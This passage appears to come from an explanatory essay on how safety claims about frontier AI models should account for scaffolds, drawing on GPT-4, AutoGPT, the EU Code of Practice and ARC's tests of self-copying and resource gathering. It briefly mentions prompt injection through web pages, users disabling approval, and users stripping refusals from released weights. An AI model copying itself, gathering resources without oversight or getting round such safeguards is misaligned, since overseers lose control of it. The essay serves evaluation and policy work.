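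OpenAI has also said that it wants to build safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use them. A safety case has to cover the whole setup, including containment, monitoring and the people on duty, so a test of the model could only be part of one. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

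### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains more detailed requirements for testing models with scaffolds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary and gives companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules from 2 August 2026. The Code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, which its drafters assumed would come from about 5 to 15 companies.

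The chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, but the companies that sign it agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the other software that people may build a model into and the computing power available to it. This addresses the mistake of judging GPT-4 without its scaffold.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces an appendix that sets out what this means for testing. A company must try to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by adjusting the scaffold and commands or training the model further. It must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and it must test the model the way people are likely to use it, with equivalent scaffolds or access to commands. To judge likely use, the company looks at products planned for the model and products that already use similar models, if it knows about them.

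OpenAI could not have tested GPT-4 in AutoGPT before March 2023, because AutoGPT did not exist. Under this rule, however, it would have had to consider AutoGPT before releasing its next major model, since it could not plausibly have claimed to be unaware of a program with 100,000 stars. The Code's examples of monitoring a model after release include watching software repositories and public forums, where anyone looking would have found Richards's code. The duties fall on the company that provides the model, so Richards would probably have had none under this chapter.

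A company must also report why it considers a model's risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must update the report if something seriously undermines the reasoning. The Code's examples include giving the model more commands, letting it use more computing power, and changes in how people build it into AI systems.

OpenAI promises similar updates in its framework, but its examples are narrower. They include further training and integration into OpenAI's own systems, but not new commands or systems built by customers. These are only examples, so OpenAI may well respond to a new AutoGPT in the same way, but it has not clearly committed to doing so.

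Other developers have also promised to look for their models' full abilities, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this promise as a common feature of their policies. It is harder to check how well they do it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers have reported with the Code's appendix. The reported methods include flexible output limits in hacking tests and scores based on five attempts in tests about weapons. Neither method is much evidence of whether the testers tried a good scaffold.

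### What a safety claim should state

When outsiders can build on a model, readers need to know which model and scaffold the testers used together and how easily someone could change that setup. The evidence from GPT-4 and its successors suggests seven such details.

| Detail | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version | ARC never tested the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released |
| Commands and permissions | GPT-4 could help someone order a chemical only after a tester gave it commands for searching and buying |
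| Scaffold | On the same GAIA questions, AutoGPT scored 5% and a later GPT-4 program scored 24% |
| Budget | A system that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 72% chance of at least one success in 12 |
| Effort to get good performance | ARC could not train GPT-4 further for its tasks, and OpenAI thought that this might change the result |
| Who can change these things | AutoGPT's user could turn off approval, and a stranger's web page could add text to the prompt |
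| When the claim lapses | New commands or a better scaffold can make an accurate claim obsolete |

The "probably not yet capable" verdict on GPT-4 is a good one to rewrite, since OpenAI published most of the details separately. With those details in one place, it would read roughly like this:

In preliminary tests before March 2023, early versions of GPT-4 were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without human help. The testers, who did not train the model for these tasks, used a simple loop that ran the model's code and let it delegate work to copies of itself. They considered what this program could do with a rented server, a small amount of money and an account for a language model API. Any customer with API access can write a different loop, add commands and spend more. The finding does not cover the released version of GPT-4, and it no longer holds for the tested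 versions if someone trains them for such tasks or if a new scaffold makes them much better at long tasks.

This version is less reassuring than the original, mainly because it puts the gaps next to the conclusion. It is still incomplete because it omits the amount of money, the number of attempts and the time the testers spent improving their prompts.

The last sentence is the hardest to write well because people can disagree about what counts as "much better". A developer could instead promise to repeat its tests whenever a public scaffold passes a measurable threshold, such as doubling the model's score on a standard set of agent tasks. On GAIA, later scaffolds would have triggered a new test of GPT-4 twice.

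### Unknown scaffolds and released weights

Testers cannot try scaffolds that have not been invented yet, but they can use the best ones available and assume that later ones will do better. The European Commission requires a safety margin partly for this reason, though nobody knows how large it should be. An evaluator who had tested GPT-4 only in AutoGPT would have needed to allow for a nearly fivefold improvement on GAIA, even if some of it came from a newer version of the model. A margin that large would make many harmless models look dangerous.

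A company that sells a model through an API can partly offset this uncertainty by running new tests when a better scaffold appears and withdrawing the model if the results are bad. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) gives up most of these options. The Code may require a company to withdraw or recall a model whose risks have become unacceptable, but a recall would not delete copies on other people's computers.

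Users can also remove the refusals, so a safety claim about such a model has to hold without refusals or the developer's limits on commands. The Code suggests holding back the weights at first as one possible safeguard. This gives the developer time to see what people build through the API while it can still withdraw the model.
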